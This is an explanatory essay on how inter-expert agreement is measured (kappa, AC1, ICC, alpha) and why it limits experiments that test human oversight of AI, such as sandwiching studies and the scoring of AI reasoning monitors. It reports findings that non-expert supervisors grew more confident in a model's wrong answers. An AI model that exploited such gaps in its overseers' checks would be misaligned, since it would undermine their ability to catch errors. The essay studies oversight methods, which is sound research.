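# How inter-expert agreement varies across science, medicine, law and policy, and what this means for testing AI oversight

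## What is expert agreement, and why does testing AI oversight depend on it?

Inter-expert agreement is how often qualified people reach the same judgement when they assess the same case separately. The cases can be scans, exam questions, contracts or grant proposals. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases on which the experts agree. Researchers often also report kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect.

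Expert agreement matters in medicine and law because what happens to a patient or defendant may depend on which doctor or judge is on duty. It also matters for research on AI oversight. To test whether people can supervise an AI system on work they could not do themselves, researchers have to find out whether the supervised work is correct. On many tasks only an expert can judge that, and if the experts disagree, researchers cannot score the experiment reliably.

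### The three roles in a sandwiching experiment

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they could not judge well unaided. These methods are difficult to test. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that the systems that most need such methods, those that broadly exceed human abilities, did not yet exist. Even if one did, it is hard to see who would grade its work.

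Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had suggested a way round this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Cotra proposed choosing a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. This is called sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between the two groups'. Cotra's leading example was health advice. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, had been trained on a great deal of medical text and could plausibly advise a sick person better than strangers on Reddit could. But it had also been trained on a lot of nonsense, and by default it wrote much as a random internet user might.

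Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into an experimental design with three roles, which in the health case look like this:

- **Non-expert supervisors** are people without medical training. They may prompt the model, question it, compare its answers with one another or retrain it. They may not ask a doctor or open a medical textbook.
- **The model** has most of the knowledge the task needs but does not reliably use it to give good advice.
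- **Expert evaluators** are clinicians. They take no part until the supervisors are convinced that the model now gives sound advice.

The clinicians then read the model's output and compare it with that of a model clinicians supervised from the start. If the two are close, the oversight method worked. If not, the researchers revise the method and repeat the whole test. They hope to find a method so dependable that supervisors get it right on the first attempt, with no clinician to correct them.

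In a reply to a reader, Cotra endorsed a strict version of the rule, in which training uses neither the experts nor any data from them. Otherwise the supervisors would be relying on expertise they are supposed to manage without. Expert judgement therefore serves only as the standard for scoring the results, and nothing else in the experiment can correct a mistake in that standard. If clinicians would divide evenly over whether a patient with certain symptoms should go to hospital tonight, the supervisors' result for that patient depends on which clinician does the marking.

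The design treats the experts as if they all give the same verdict. Another reader of Cotra's post stated this assumption, writing that people do not disagree much about the standards for judging medical advice. That is a factual claim about clinicians, and the design depends heavily on whether it is true.

### From experts to stored answers

Most experiments do not involve experts. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that came with an answer key, which took the place of experts. A reference answer is an answer that a test treats as correct. An oversight testbed is a set of tasks with reference answers or expert scores, on which researchers try out an oversight method.

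Their testbed combined MMLU, a collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level, with QuALITY, which asks about short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little time to read the story, so an "expert" on QuALITY is in effect someone with more time. On MMLU, participants scored 57.2% alone, the model scored at best 65.6% without them, and participants chatting with the model scored 75.4%. On QuALITY, the corresponding figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. These results come from only four people per question set. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each group who outperformed the model unaided, because that person could not represent a non-expert supervisor.

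Each of those percentages is a rate of matching the answer key, except the 90% that Bowman and colleagues list for experts on MMLU. The makers of the question set had earlier guessed that a committee of specialists would score 90%.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests that asking supervisors whether they are satisfied can't replace an answer key. In one of its studies, participants checked GPT-4's answers by doing research online and became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. The same team also re-examined Bowman and colleagues' MMLU data and found that participants who exchanged more than one turn with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people may simply have answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which would raise the score without any skill at catching errors. The researchers needed answers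 they could treat as right to make either finding.

More recent work relies even less directly on experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) keeps the three roles but applies them to people who want a website and cannot write a professional specification for one. The score is the share of requirements in a target document that the model's specification meets. Across 37 test cases, language models wrote the target documents from information about real websites, played most of the users and did most of the marking. The researchers compared the simulated users with real ones and had people score some of the finished sites. Using models in these roles makes experiments cheap to run, but the marks are useful only to the extent that they match those competent people would give, so the test still depends on what competent people would say.

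### Agreement, consistency, consensus and correctness

The word "agreement" can refer to four different facts about experts. Suppose a model advises a patient with chest pain to wait until morning, and two clinicians each mark that advice safe or unsafe.

If they work separately and give the same mark, that is inter-expert agreement.

A clinician is self-consistent if they give the same advice the same mark three months later, without recognising it. Both clinicians may be self-consistent and still disagree with each other every time, because one worries more about missed heart attacks and the other about crowded emergency rooms. That is a real difference of opinion, and asking them again will not remove it. If experts cannot reproduce their own marks, that suggests a vague question, a borderline case or inattention, and averaging several judgements may help.

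When two experts disagree, they can talk until they settle on one mark, or a senior colleague can decide. This is called adjudication. It may well improve the verdict, since one expert may have noticed something the other missed, but it may also just favor whoever is more senior or more stubborn. Either way, every case ends up with one answer, so the experts look unanimous even if they disagreed at first. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), a study of AI systems used as judges, two people separately compared 50 pairs of answers to financial questions. They agreed on all 50 about whether the final answers were equivalent and on 49 about which was better, and a third person decided the remaining one. The released data mark where adjudication happened, but the final labels alone would have looked just as unanimous if the two had disagreed on 20 pairs.

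Experts can agree and still be wrong, since those who trained on the same textbooks can share the same mistake. When a panel disagrees with an answer key, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents stop or carry on at the right points in a long analysis. The majority of its expert reviewers rejected the reference answer on four of 20 "go" cases and one of 40 "no-go" cases. The researchers had fixed their scoring beforehand and left all five labels unchanged. This kept them from adjusting the test after seeing the reviews, but it leaves open who was right about those five cases. *DMAIC-Bench* presents its agreement figures as measures of reviewer consistency, and such figures can't show more than that on their own.

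### Answering blind and approving an answer

One way to check a reference answer is to ask an expert for a blind answer, meaning one given before the expert sees the reference answer or anyone else's, and compare the two. The other is to show the expert the reference answer, usually with the reasoning behind it, and ask whether it is acceptable. Approving an answer is easier than producing one, and an expert may approve several different answers to the same question.

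In *ChemExplain* (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026), eight chemists answered multiple-choice questions in which they looked at a molecule or a reaction and chose the visible feature that best explained an observed effect. The reference answer came from the published paper that reported the effect. Without the paper, the chemists picked the reference answer 73.3% of the time on average. The same chemists then read the supporting evidence and rated each question for quality, including whether the reference answer was clearly the best one, and all 600 questions passed.

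The 73% and 100% figures measure different things. The first is a share of individual answers, while the second is a share of questions, based on the average rating of eight people over four qualities. At least five of the eight chemists had chosen the reference answer blind on 94.0% of questions, and it was the most popular option on 99.7%. The chemists had also learned something from the evidence they saw between answering and rating, which is a good reason to change one's mind. They did not approve questions indiscriminately, and gave 60 that an automated screen had already rejected a lower average rating (3.68 out of 5, against 4.53). Still, a reader who saw only the approvals would not know that a typical chemist working alone misses the reference answer about one time in four.

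The blind answers also show whether the chemists who missed the reference answer agreed on another one, which approvals cannot show. If another option were equally defensible, those chemists should have tended to choose it. Chen and colleagues found that, on 321 of the 414 questions that two or three chemists got wrong, those chemists chose different wrong options. If "different" means "not all the same", that is almost exactly the number expected from random picking among the three wrong options. So the errors look like separate mistakes rather than a shared alternative view. This is about as close as agreement data can come to evidence that the reference answers are correct, and it works only because the chemists answered independently.

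A similar two-step check in machine learning gave a less reassuring result. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment designs from published papers and made altered versions, each with a deliberate flaw. Reviewers with graduate training first chose the sounder design without knowing which was the original, then saw the intended flaw and judged whether it was real and serious. From these verdicts, the researchers estimate that 86% of their items are valid. Because only one reviewer saw each item, this figure is an approval rate and can't be used to measure agreement between experts. When reviewers withheld approval, they mostly accepted that the method had changed but doubted that it was clearly worse, and some called it a legitimate alternative.

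Other teams have started to require people to make their own judgements before seeing the automated ones. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators had to write their own marking scheme and grade the model's answer with it before they could see the automated scheme and grade. In *RITE* (2026), a test of how AI shopping agents cope with faulty tools, three people judged each of 100 runs blind and only afterwards said whether they agreed with the automatic labels. The blind judgements are the main check, and the later approvals are a supplement.

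### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

Some tasks don't need an expert panel because a program can check the results, such as whether code passes its tests or whether a change made a model train faster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan note that AI has made rapid progress on such verifiable tasks, and they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on these and on open-ended tasks. Open-ended tasks include deciding which hypothesis is worth testing or when to abandon an approach.

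Their evidence is a study that all three carried out with others. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering unaided and wrote up their results. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the write-ups as conference reviewers would, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, which are clear rejections.

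The sample is only two papers, and newer models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading, and that each had already answered the question in their own way. Bias seems unlikely to explain the result here, because the AI reviewers that the agents consulted never recommended acceptance either, over dozens of rounds of revision. But it could affect the verdict on a paper nearer the borderline. Anonymous peer review, the usual alternative, can also be inconsistent. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

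So experts' judgement measures the open-ended side of the gap, where oversight is also hardest. Cotra deliberately aimed sandwiching at "fuzzy" tasks, which have no simple automatic signal of success, and set aside the board game Go because a program can determine who won. Ebadian and colleagues similarly argue that as AI systems propose and review more research experiments, oversight comes to depend on judging whether a design supports its claim. They call this a scalable-oversight problem.

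The experts' lead is also narrowing. On the 600 chemistry questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 76.7%, above the average chemist and a little below the best one, who scored 80.0%. One chemist noted which questions fell within his specialty. He scored 94.1% on those, compared with the model's 70.6%, and 42.3% on the rest, compared with the model's 84.6%. Sandwiching is still possible on these questions, but only if the evaluators' specialties closely match each question, which leaves fewer people to compare with one another.

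Cotra considered what to do once no human outperforms the model on some task, leaving nothing to compare it with. Cotra tentatively suggested that methods that had worked in sandwiching experiments would have a good chance of still working. Confidence in a system whose work nobody can grade would then rest on scores from the earlier period, when experts could still do the grading.

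## How is agreement measured, and can figures from different fields be compared?

Suppose two clinicians separately mark 100 answers from a medical chatbot as safe or unsafe, with these results:

| | B says safe | B says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says safe | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| A says unsafe | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They gave the same mark to 45 + 45 answers, so percent agreement is 90%. But there are only two marks to choose from, and two people who never read the answers would match fairly often too. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa in 1960 to allow for that:

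κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, here 0.90. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, if each clinician had assigned "safe" and "unsafe" at random but in the same proportions as before. Each used "safe" half the time, so both would label 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of answers "safe" and another 25% "unsafe", which makes Pe 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, so the clinicians got 80% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa would be negative if they had agreed less often than expected by chance.

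With more than two experts, "percent agreement" becomes ambiguous. If five of six psychiatrists give a patient the same diagnosis, 10 of the 15 pairs agree, which is 67%. A study that counts only unanimous cases as agreement counts the same patient as a disagreement. *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients* (Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark, 2018) reports 17% agreement and a kappa of 0.43 for six psychiatrists who classified 30 patients. The 17% counts only patients on whom all six agreed, while the kappa is calculated from pairs. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a University of York teaching page, proves that kappa can't be higher than the percent agreement it is calculated from, so at least 43% of the pairs must have agreed.

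### When one answer is rare

Now keep the clinicians' agreement at 90% and make unsafe answers rarer. In each row below, the 10 disagreements run five in each direction.

| Share each clinician calls unsafe | Both say safe | Both say unsafe | Pe | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 45 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 70 | 20 | 0.625 | 0.73 |
| 10% | 85 | 5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 90 | 0 | 0.905 | −0.05 |

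Two clinicians who each call 95% of answers safe would match on 90.5% of them by chance. If they match on only 90%, their agreement is slightly worse than chance, and they never both call the same answer unsafe.

*High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) made this the best-known complaint about kappa and paired it with a second paradox, that kappa depends on the direction of disagreements. Suppose two clinicians rate 100 answers. They agree that 60 are safe and 10 are unsafe, and disagree on the other 30. If each clinician calls 15 of those 30 safe, kappa is 0.20. If clinician A calls all 30 safe and clinician B calls them all unsafe, kappa rises to 0.29. Two people with such different habits would agree less often by chance, so Pe is lower and the same 70% agreement gives a higher kappa.

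Low kappas of this kind appear in *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), in which two raters scored AI models built for geographic data. They agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The formula gives 0.00 for the first attribute if one rater gave every model the same score. It can't give 0.00 for the second, so that figure is a placeholder and doesn't measure the raters' agreement. If both raters gave all 14 models the same score, Pe is 1 and the calculation is zero divided by zero. If their scores varied, kappa would be 1.

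### Other coefficients

Cohen's kappa suits studies in which two raters each assign every case to one category. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) explains which alternatives suit other study designs.

Fleiss' kappa is for three or more raters. It measures agreement on a case as the share of pairs of raters who chose the same category. If N raters judge the case and n of them choose a given category, this share is the sum of n(n − 1) over all categories, divided by N(N − 1). Po is the average of this share over all cases. To get Pe, we pool all the raters' answers, find each category's share of the total, and add up the squares of those shares. Pooling also removes the second paradox. In the example with the lenient clinician, kappa calculated from pooled answers stays at 0.20 whichever way the disagreements run.

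Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses when the answers are ordered, such as "stay at home", "see a doctor this week", "see a doctor today" and "call an ambulance". On a four-step scale, a one-step disagreement counts a third as much as the widest possible one with linear weights, and a ninth as much with quadratic weights. The choice of weights can change the figure a great deal. In the geospatial study, the raters disagreed most often about how easy the models were to obtain and run, but always by a single level, and the quadratic-weighted kappa was still 0.912.

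Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement rather than agreement, as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works for any number of raters and for categories, rankings or numerical scores, provided the researcher specifies how far apart any two answers are. It also allows for missing ratings, which makes it useful when each member of a panel marks only some of the cases. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that for yes/no labels with no missing ratings, alpha differs from the pooled kappa only by a small-sample adjustment.

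Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different Pe, and researchers mostly use it when nearly all cases fall into one category. AC2 adds partial credit for ordered answers.

The intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, measures agreement on numerical scores, such as marks out of 100. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases rather than from the raters, so it depends on how varied the cases are. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram hardly matters for adults, whose weights run from 50 to over 100 kg, but it matters a lot for newborns. If, to use invented figures, the standard deviation of weight is 15 kg among adults and 0.5 kg among newborns, the same scales have an ICC of 0.999 for adults and 0.50 for newborns.

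The ICC has several versions, and papers do not always specify which one they used. Some versions measure the reliability of a single rater's score, and others that of a panel's average, which is higher. An ICC of 0.40 for one rater becomes 0.77 for the average of five. Some versions also ignore constant differences between raters, so two graders count as fully consistent even if one always gives 10 points less than the other. Ordinary correlation ignores these differences too, and the textbook chapter *Reliability and measurement error* calls it useless for assessing systematic error.

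Measured agreement can depend more on the choice of coefficient than on the experts. Ten Hove and colleagues calculated up to 20 coefficients on each of four data sets. For an artificial data set in which four raters scored the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, the results ranged from 0.04 to 0.92. Even among coefficients meant for that kind of scale, the lowest was 0.10. They suggest that the coefficients can't all be measuring the same thing, because some define reliability by exact matches between ratings and others by shares of variance.

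### Does kappa understate agreement on rare categories?

Critics of kappa think the low values it gives in lopsided samples are wrong. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives a table of 125 people in which two raters both find a trait in 118 and disagree on the other seven. The raters agree on 94.4% of cases, yet the pooled kappa is −0.03.

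Gwet's argument uses a simple model of rater skill. If two raters each classify 95% of cases correctly, whichever category a case belongs to, and make their mistakes independently, they will agree on 90.5% of cases however common the trait is. But by Gwet's equations, their kappa falls from 0.81 when half the people have the trait to 0.45 when one in 20 has it and 0.14 when one in 100 has it, even though the raters' accuracy hasn't changed.

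Gwet argues that the problem lies in how Cohen defined Pe. Cohen's Pe is the agreement expected if the raters had ignored every case, whereas real experts guess only when they are unsure. AC1 is meant to count only the chance agreement that comes from those guesses. Gwet assumed that a guess is a coin toss, so two raters agree half the time when at least one of them is guessing. The share of cases with a guess is unknown, so Gwet approximated it as 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the raters put in one of the two categories. Multiplying this by a half gives Pe = 2π(1 − π). In the four rows of the table above, AC1 rises slightly as unsafe answers become rarer, from 0.80 to 0.84, 0.88 and 0.89.

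Zec and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend a measure such as AC1 when one outcome makes up more than 60% of cases. That threshold seems too low, because kappa for Gwet's 95%-accurate raters is still 0.80 when one outcome makes up 60% of cases.

Defenders of kappa reply that agreement on a common category is easy to get and carries little information. *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) gives the example of two raters who each call 90% of cases positive. They can disagree on at most 20% of cases, so 80% is the lowest agreement possible. At 80% agreement, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. AC1 can also be high for raters who don't look at the cases. Two clinicians who each labelled 95% of answers "safe" at random would get about 0.90. This happens because Gwet's Pe equals the *disagreement* expected from independent raters,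 which shrinks as one category becomes dominant. Vach and Gerke find it counterintuitive to compare observed agreement with expected disagreement.

Both sides have the arithmetic right, but I think the defenders interpret the numbers better. Gwet's raters are skilled, but when one person in 100 has the trait, someone who said "no" every time would be right more often than they are. Such a sample gives experts little chance to show they can tell the categories apart, so both a low kappa and a high percent agreement are weak evidence about their skill. The margins of error also support this reading. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.68 to 0.92 in the first row of the table and about 0.15 to 0.75 in the third, where kappa is 0.44.

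De Vet and colleagues propose avoiding the dispute by reporting agreement separately for each category. If both clinicians say "unsafe" a times, and one says it without the other b + c times, their agreement on "unsafe" is 2a / (2a + b + c). This is the chance that when one clinician calls an answer unsafe, the other will too. It falls from 90% in the first row to 80%, 50% and then 0%, while agreement on "safe" rises from 90% to 95%. De Vet and colleagues argue that doctors want to know whether a colleague would back up a particular diagnosis, which this figure shows and kappa doesn't, because kappa also reflects the mix of patients. In a test of AI oversight, dangerous answers are often rare, so 90% overall agreement can hide complete disagreement about which answers are dangerous.

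Odd coefficients can also come from grader error rather than rarity. *Exposía* (2026), which covers the grading of students' research proposals, reports several criteria with high raw agreement and negative coefficients. Some of these came from marks that the graders rarely gave. But on one criterion, whether a proposal included its metadata, every proposal did, and all the disagreements came from one grader who had not applied the check properly. The researchers could separate these causes only because they looked at the individual disagreements. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, so that nobody picks the most flattering one afterwards, and reporting the raw agreement and the share of each category next to it.

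### What counts as good agreement?

Landis and Koch (1977), in *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data*, supplied the labels that most researchers still use:

| Kappa | Label |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect |

The cut-offs are conventions. Landis and Koch called them arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. For one group of patients, kappa was 0.30 ("fair") when only exact matches counted and 0.79 ("substantial") when neighbouring classes also counted as matches.

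Other fields use different thresholds. Content analysts, who sort texts into categories, tend to want at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. A kappa of 0.65 is "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale but too low for a content analyst to use. The York teaching page points out that the level needed depends on what the judgement is for. A figure that is good enough for sorting papers by topic may be too low for deciding who has surgery.

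The labels are also meant only for kappa. In the third row of the clinicians' table, kappa is 0.44, or "moderate", while AC1 is 0.88, which would be "almost perfect" on the same scale. For this reason, Vach and Gerke object to using the scale for AC1, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, a review for radiologists, repeats the warning.

### Comparing one field with another

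A reader can convert between kappa and percent agreement only if the study reports how often its experts gave each answer. Those shares determine Pe, the agreement expected by chance, and percent agreement is then Po = Pe + κ(1 − Pe). A kappa of 0.60 corresponds to 70% agreement on a question with four equally common answers, 80% on an evenly balanced yes/no question, and 93% on a yes/no question where each expert says "yes" 90% of the time.

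Conversion doesn't make two studies comparable, though. Five things need to match, at least roughly:

- the number of options
- the base rates, meaning how common each answer is
- whether the experts answered blind
- how the researchers chose the cases
- who counted as an expert

The number of possible answers affects both observed agreement and kappa. *Kappa and Rater Accuracy* shows that, in a simple model of expert error, observed agreement depends only on the raters' accuracy and the number of possible answers. If experts are right 80% of the time and otherwise choose at random among the wrong answers, they agree 68% of the time on a balanced yes/no question, with a kappa of 0.36. On a question with four equally common answers, they agree slightly less often, 65% of the time, but their kappa rises to 0.54 even though they are no more accurate.

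Long checklists cause a related problem, because every box that two experts both leave empty can count as a match. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three people looked for 31 types of bias in news sentences. On one sentence, the first person picked two types and the other two picked entirely different ones, yet agreement across all the boxes was 89%. Adding irrelevant boxes would raise that figure further. Whether empty boxes should count depends on the task. They matter more in aircraft inspection, for example, where confirming that a defect is absent is a large part of the engineer's job.

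Base rates often differ because of how researchers choose cases. A screening clinic sees mostly healthy people, while a research collection may hold equal numbers of healthy and sick ones. For Gwet's raters, that difference alone could move kappa from 0.14 to 0.81. The difficulty of the cases also affects agreement. Experts who always agree on easy cases and agree 60% of the time on hard ones will agree on 92% of a set with one hard case in five, and on 80% of a set that is half hard. Both figures are accurate, and the difference between them comes entirely from the mix of cases.

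Blind answers matter because kappa's correction for chance assumes that experts judge independently. Information other than a colleague's answer can shift judgements too. De Vet and colleagues discuss a study in which rheumatologists compared pairs of X-rays from 46 patients to see whether joint damage had progressed. In figures invented to resemble its results, the doctors saw progression in 80% of patients when they knew which X-ray was taken first and in 37% when they did not. They agreed on 83% of patients either way, but kappa was 0.45 when they knew the order and 0.63 when they didn't.

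A job title may be too coarse a way to decide who counts as an expert. One chemist in *ChemExplain* did far better within his specialty than outside it, so a panel of "chemists" could produce very different figures depending on how well their specialties matched the questions. Experts who have worked together for years may also agree because they share habits that outsiders don't have, so a study that recruits from one hospital department can't show how often doctors in general agree.

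These differences can make kappa rank two fields in the opposite order from percentage agreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two experts in one field agree on 55% of questions with four equally common answers. Chance agreement is 25%, so κ = (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. In another field, two experts agree on 75% of yes/no questions, but each says "yes" 80% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.22.

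AC1 would restore the original order, giving the four-option experts 0.40 and the yes/no experts 0.63. Kappa is the better guide here, as agreement on each separate answer shows. If the four-option experts are equally consistent on every answer, then whichever answer one gives, the other agrees 55% of the time. When one yes/no expert answers "yes", the other agrees 84% of the time, but when one answers "no", the other agrees only 38% of the time.

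## How often do scientists agree on answers to physics, chemistry and biology questions?

Scientists agree very often on some tasks and much less on others, even though questions in the natural sciences usually have one right answer. In one recent physics study, six people assessed the same 18 solutions, and their pairwise agreement ranged from 93% to 43% depending on which question they had to answer about each solution.

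### Physicists marking AI solutions

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues tested AI monitors, which read another model's written reasoning and flag mistakes. To score the monitors, they first needed people to find the mistakes. They took physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions introduced by Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025). Three leading models each answered these physics questions in numbered steps.

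Before the main study, the lead author marked nine solutions as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently marked 18 more solutions, covering six questions. They agreed as follows:

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement | Chance agreement (estimate) | Kappa (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the final answer right? | 93.0% | 55% | 0.85 |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% | 50% | 0.72 |
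| Which step is the first wrong one? | 43.4% | 15% | 0.33 |

The last two columns use chance rates calculated from the 237 solutions in the main study. In that study, 65% of final answers were right, 45% of solutions contained an error, and two markers picking steps at random would have matched about 15% of the time. The kappas are rough because the pilot had only six questions.

Yeadon and colleagues say it is straightforward to decide whether a final answer is right, and the annotators were unanimous on 15 of the 18 solutions. If all six marked every solution, the 93.0% figure is possible only if one annotator disagreed with the rest on two of the other three solutions and the group split three to three on the last.

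Finding the first wrong step is harder because the annotator has to follow the derivation closely and judge every claim before the mistake. If adjacent steps count as a match, agreement rises to 64.3% of pairs. The annotators disagreed most about exploration, where a model tries an approach and drops it when it fails. The team later decided that a dropped approach is not an error in itself, but a false claim made while trying it is. Agreement might have been higher if the annotators had used that rule from the start.

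The annotators also rated each solution's coherence and sorted the errors into types, but Yeadon and colleagues dropped both measures. On coherence, 92.2% of the 103 ratings were identical, so percent agreement would have looked excellent even though the ratings carried almost no information.

In the main study, physicists marked 174 of the 237 solutions. Nearly every solution had only one human marker, so the results can't show how often physicists agree. The researchers compared the physicists' labels with labels that two AI models produced by debating each solution. The two sets matched on 95.6% of final answers and on 79.3% of judgements about whether there was an error. Where both sets included a first wrong step, it was the same step 51.4% of the time.

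The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. These rulings set the final label for 42 of the 237 solutions. They set a larger share, 16 of 24, in the most important cases, where a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning and anyone who checked only the answer would have passed the solution.

### Chemists answering without the source paper

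Eight chemists answered the 600 four-option questions in *ChemExplain*. Their average accuracy was 73.3%, and at least five of them chose the reference answer on 94.0% of the questions. Neither figure measures how often two chemists agreed, but that can be calculated from the vote counts that Chen and colleagues published. For example, if seven of the eight chemists chose the reference answer to a question, 21 of the 28 possible pairs gave the same answer.

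| Chemists choosing the reference answer | Questions | Pairs matching on it, per question |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50 | 28 |
| 7 | 100 | 21 |
| 6 | 210 | 15 |
| 5 | 204 | 10 |
| 4 or fewer | 36 | about 6 |

That makes about 8,900 matching pairs out of 16,800, or 53%. Some pairs of chemists also chose the same wrong answer. If chemists who missed the reference answer chose among the three wrong options at random, which is roughly what their errors look like, these pairs number about 350 and bring agreement to 55%. Chen and colleagues randomised the position of the right answer, so chance agreement should be about 25%. Kappa is then (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.40. It would be 0.37 if no two chemists had chosen the same wrong answer.

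Two chemists picked from this panel would give different answers to nearly half the questions, yet a majority of the panel almost always chose the reference answer. Voting explains most of this difference, because if each chemist independently had a 73.3% chance of being right on every question, at least five of them, a majority, would be right on 86% of questions.

The actual figure of 94% is even higher. This is surprising because some questions are usually harder for everyone, which should have made the whole panel do badly more often than this simple model predicts. Complementary specialties could explain the higher figure, because a question outside one chemist's field would often fall within another's.

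Experts can agree far more often on questions within their specialty than on questions outside it. One panel member was 94.1% accurate within his own field and 42.3% accurate outside it. If errors were independent and random, two chemists who were both 94.1% accurate would agree on 89% of questions, with a kappa of 0.85, while two who were both 42.3% accurate would agree on 29%, with a kappa of 0.05. These figures are only illustrative, since they rest on one person, who decided for himself what counted as his field. But they suggest that the panel's kappa of 0.40 combines strong agreement among specialists with near-chance agreement among people outside their specialty.

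When the same eight chemists rated the quality of the same 600 questions from 1 to 5, their agreement coefficient was much higher, with an average AC2 of 0.913. They had seen the supporting evidence by then, but the coefficient was higher mainly because of how AC2 treats ratings like these.

With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, two ratings one step apart get 94% of the credit for an exact match. Two raters who ignored the questions and tossed a coin between 4 and 5 for each one would match half the time and be one step apart the other half, so their weighted agreement would be 0.97. Chance agreement for such ratings under AC2 is 0.47, so their AC2 would be (0.97 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) = 0.94. Their average rating would be 4.5, almost the same as the chemists' 4.53, and their AC2 would be slightly higher than the chemists'.

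Chen and colleagues chose AC2 because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, which tends to lower kappa. That is a reasonable concern, but the high AC2 shows only that the chemists thought nearly all the questions were good, not that they agreed about which were better. Their lower ratings for questions that an automated screen had rejected are better evidence of such agreement.

Chemists can also agree closely on judgements about reasoning if the task is narrow enough. Three chemists independently classified 850 wrong answers from AI models by whether the model had misread the picture, lacked the chemistry knowledge, or understood both but picked the wrong explanation. They gave the same classification in 96.5% of cases, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.94. These chemists already knew that each answer was wrong and had three labels to choose from, whereas Yeadon and colleagues'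 annotators had to determine whether a long derivation contained a mistake and then locate it.

### How often do experts reject HLE's reference answers?

For biology, the evidence in these studies comes from people who checked existing answers, mostly in HLE. HLE is deliberately hard, and its organisers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, offered $500,000 in prizes for questions that leading AI models could not answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper, describes each question's solution as "unambiguous and easily verifiable".

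Contributors could submit a question only if the models failed it. This rule also lets through questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that gives the right answer appears to have failed. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review. If 3% of the attempts (an invented figure) had a wrong reference answer and the models "failed" all of these, those 2,100 questions would make up 16% of the 13,000.

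Reviewers with graduate degrees then had to catch the errors. But Phan and colleagues did not require them to check a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes.

Phan and colleagues later audited two samples of the questions to measure how often experts disputed the answers. Students from leading American universities worked through the sampled questions in full. When an auditor found an error, the auditor, the organisers and the question's author discussed it until they agreed. After the first audit, the organisers removed or rewrote questions with similar faults, then audited a new sample. Phan and colleagues reported an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the public questions.

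This rate compares experts with the answer key, so it doesn't show how often two experts would agree with each other. Suppose two auditors each reject 15.4% of the reference answers. They would agree on every question if they rejected the same answers and gave the same alternatives, but on only 69% if they never rejected the same answer.

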